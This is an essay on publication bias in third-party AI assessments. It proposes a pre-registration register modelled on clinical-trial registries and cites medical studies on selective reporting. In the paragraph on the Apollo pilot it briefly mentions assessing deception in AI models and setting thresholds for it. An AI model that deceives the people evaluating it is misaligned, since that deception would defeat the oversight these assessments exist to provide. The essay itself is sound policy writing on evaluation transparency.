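Even complete and accurate reports mislead readers if only the favourable ones are published. An assistant that makes wrong refunds slightly more often than the retailer allows has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 test conversations without a failure. If the retailer commissions five such assessments from different firms and publishes only those the assistant passes, the chance that it passes at least one rises to more than 22%.

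Few people outside a company can tell whether this is happening. METR let companies withdraw silently from its early 2026 exercise, so the report's readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

Medicine has had the same problem for decades and has measured it. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, which companies had registered with the agency. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and three were published as negative. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when by the FDA's count 51%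 had. This comparison was possible only because the FDA's list included trials regardless of their results.

A public register could do the same for AI assessments. Before testing starts, the developer and assessor would record the system and version, the claims, the thresholds, the assessor's name and the expected reporting date. They would agree to publish by default within, say, 90 days of the end of testing, with a longer delay only for a security flaw awaiting repair. If either side stopped the assessment, the entry would stay on the register with the reason.

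Registration may also discourage researchers from changing their plans to make their results look better. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large US trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main outcome in advance, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of 25 afterwards. Other things also changed in those years, including the quality of ordinary treatment, so registration may explain only part of the fall.

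The OpenAI pilots have part of this. Transluce announced its subject, duration and publication terms about three weeks before the work was due to begin, and Apollo has announced its four questions and two reports. If either report doesn't appear, people will ask why. But the announcements don't include thresholds, so an assessor could still wait until after seeing the results to decide how much deception in a model is too much.

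An AI register would have gaps that a medical one doesn't. A drug company needs trials to get a drug approved, but the retailer can test its assistant privately as often as it likes and commission a registered assessment only when it expects to pass. The published report would then be sound evidence about the version tested, but a poor guide to how often such assistants fail. Some developers would also object that an entry reveals an unreleased product. The register's operator could date-stamp such an entry and keep it sealed until the release or a fixed deadline.

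A duty to publish also needs someone to enforce it. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year of completion. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that sponsors had met the deadline for only 41% of 4,209 trials, and had posted results, on time or late, for 64%. Regulators could have imposed fines but had not. For an AI assessment, the contract could instead give the assessor the right to publish once the deadline passes, so that a developer could not suppress the report by doing nothing.
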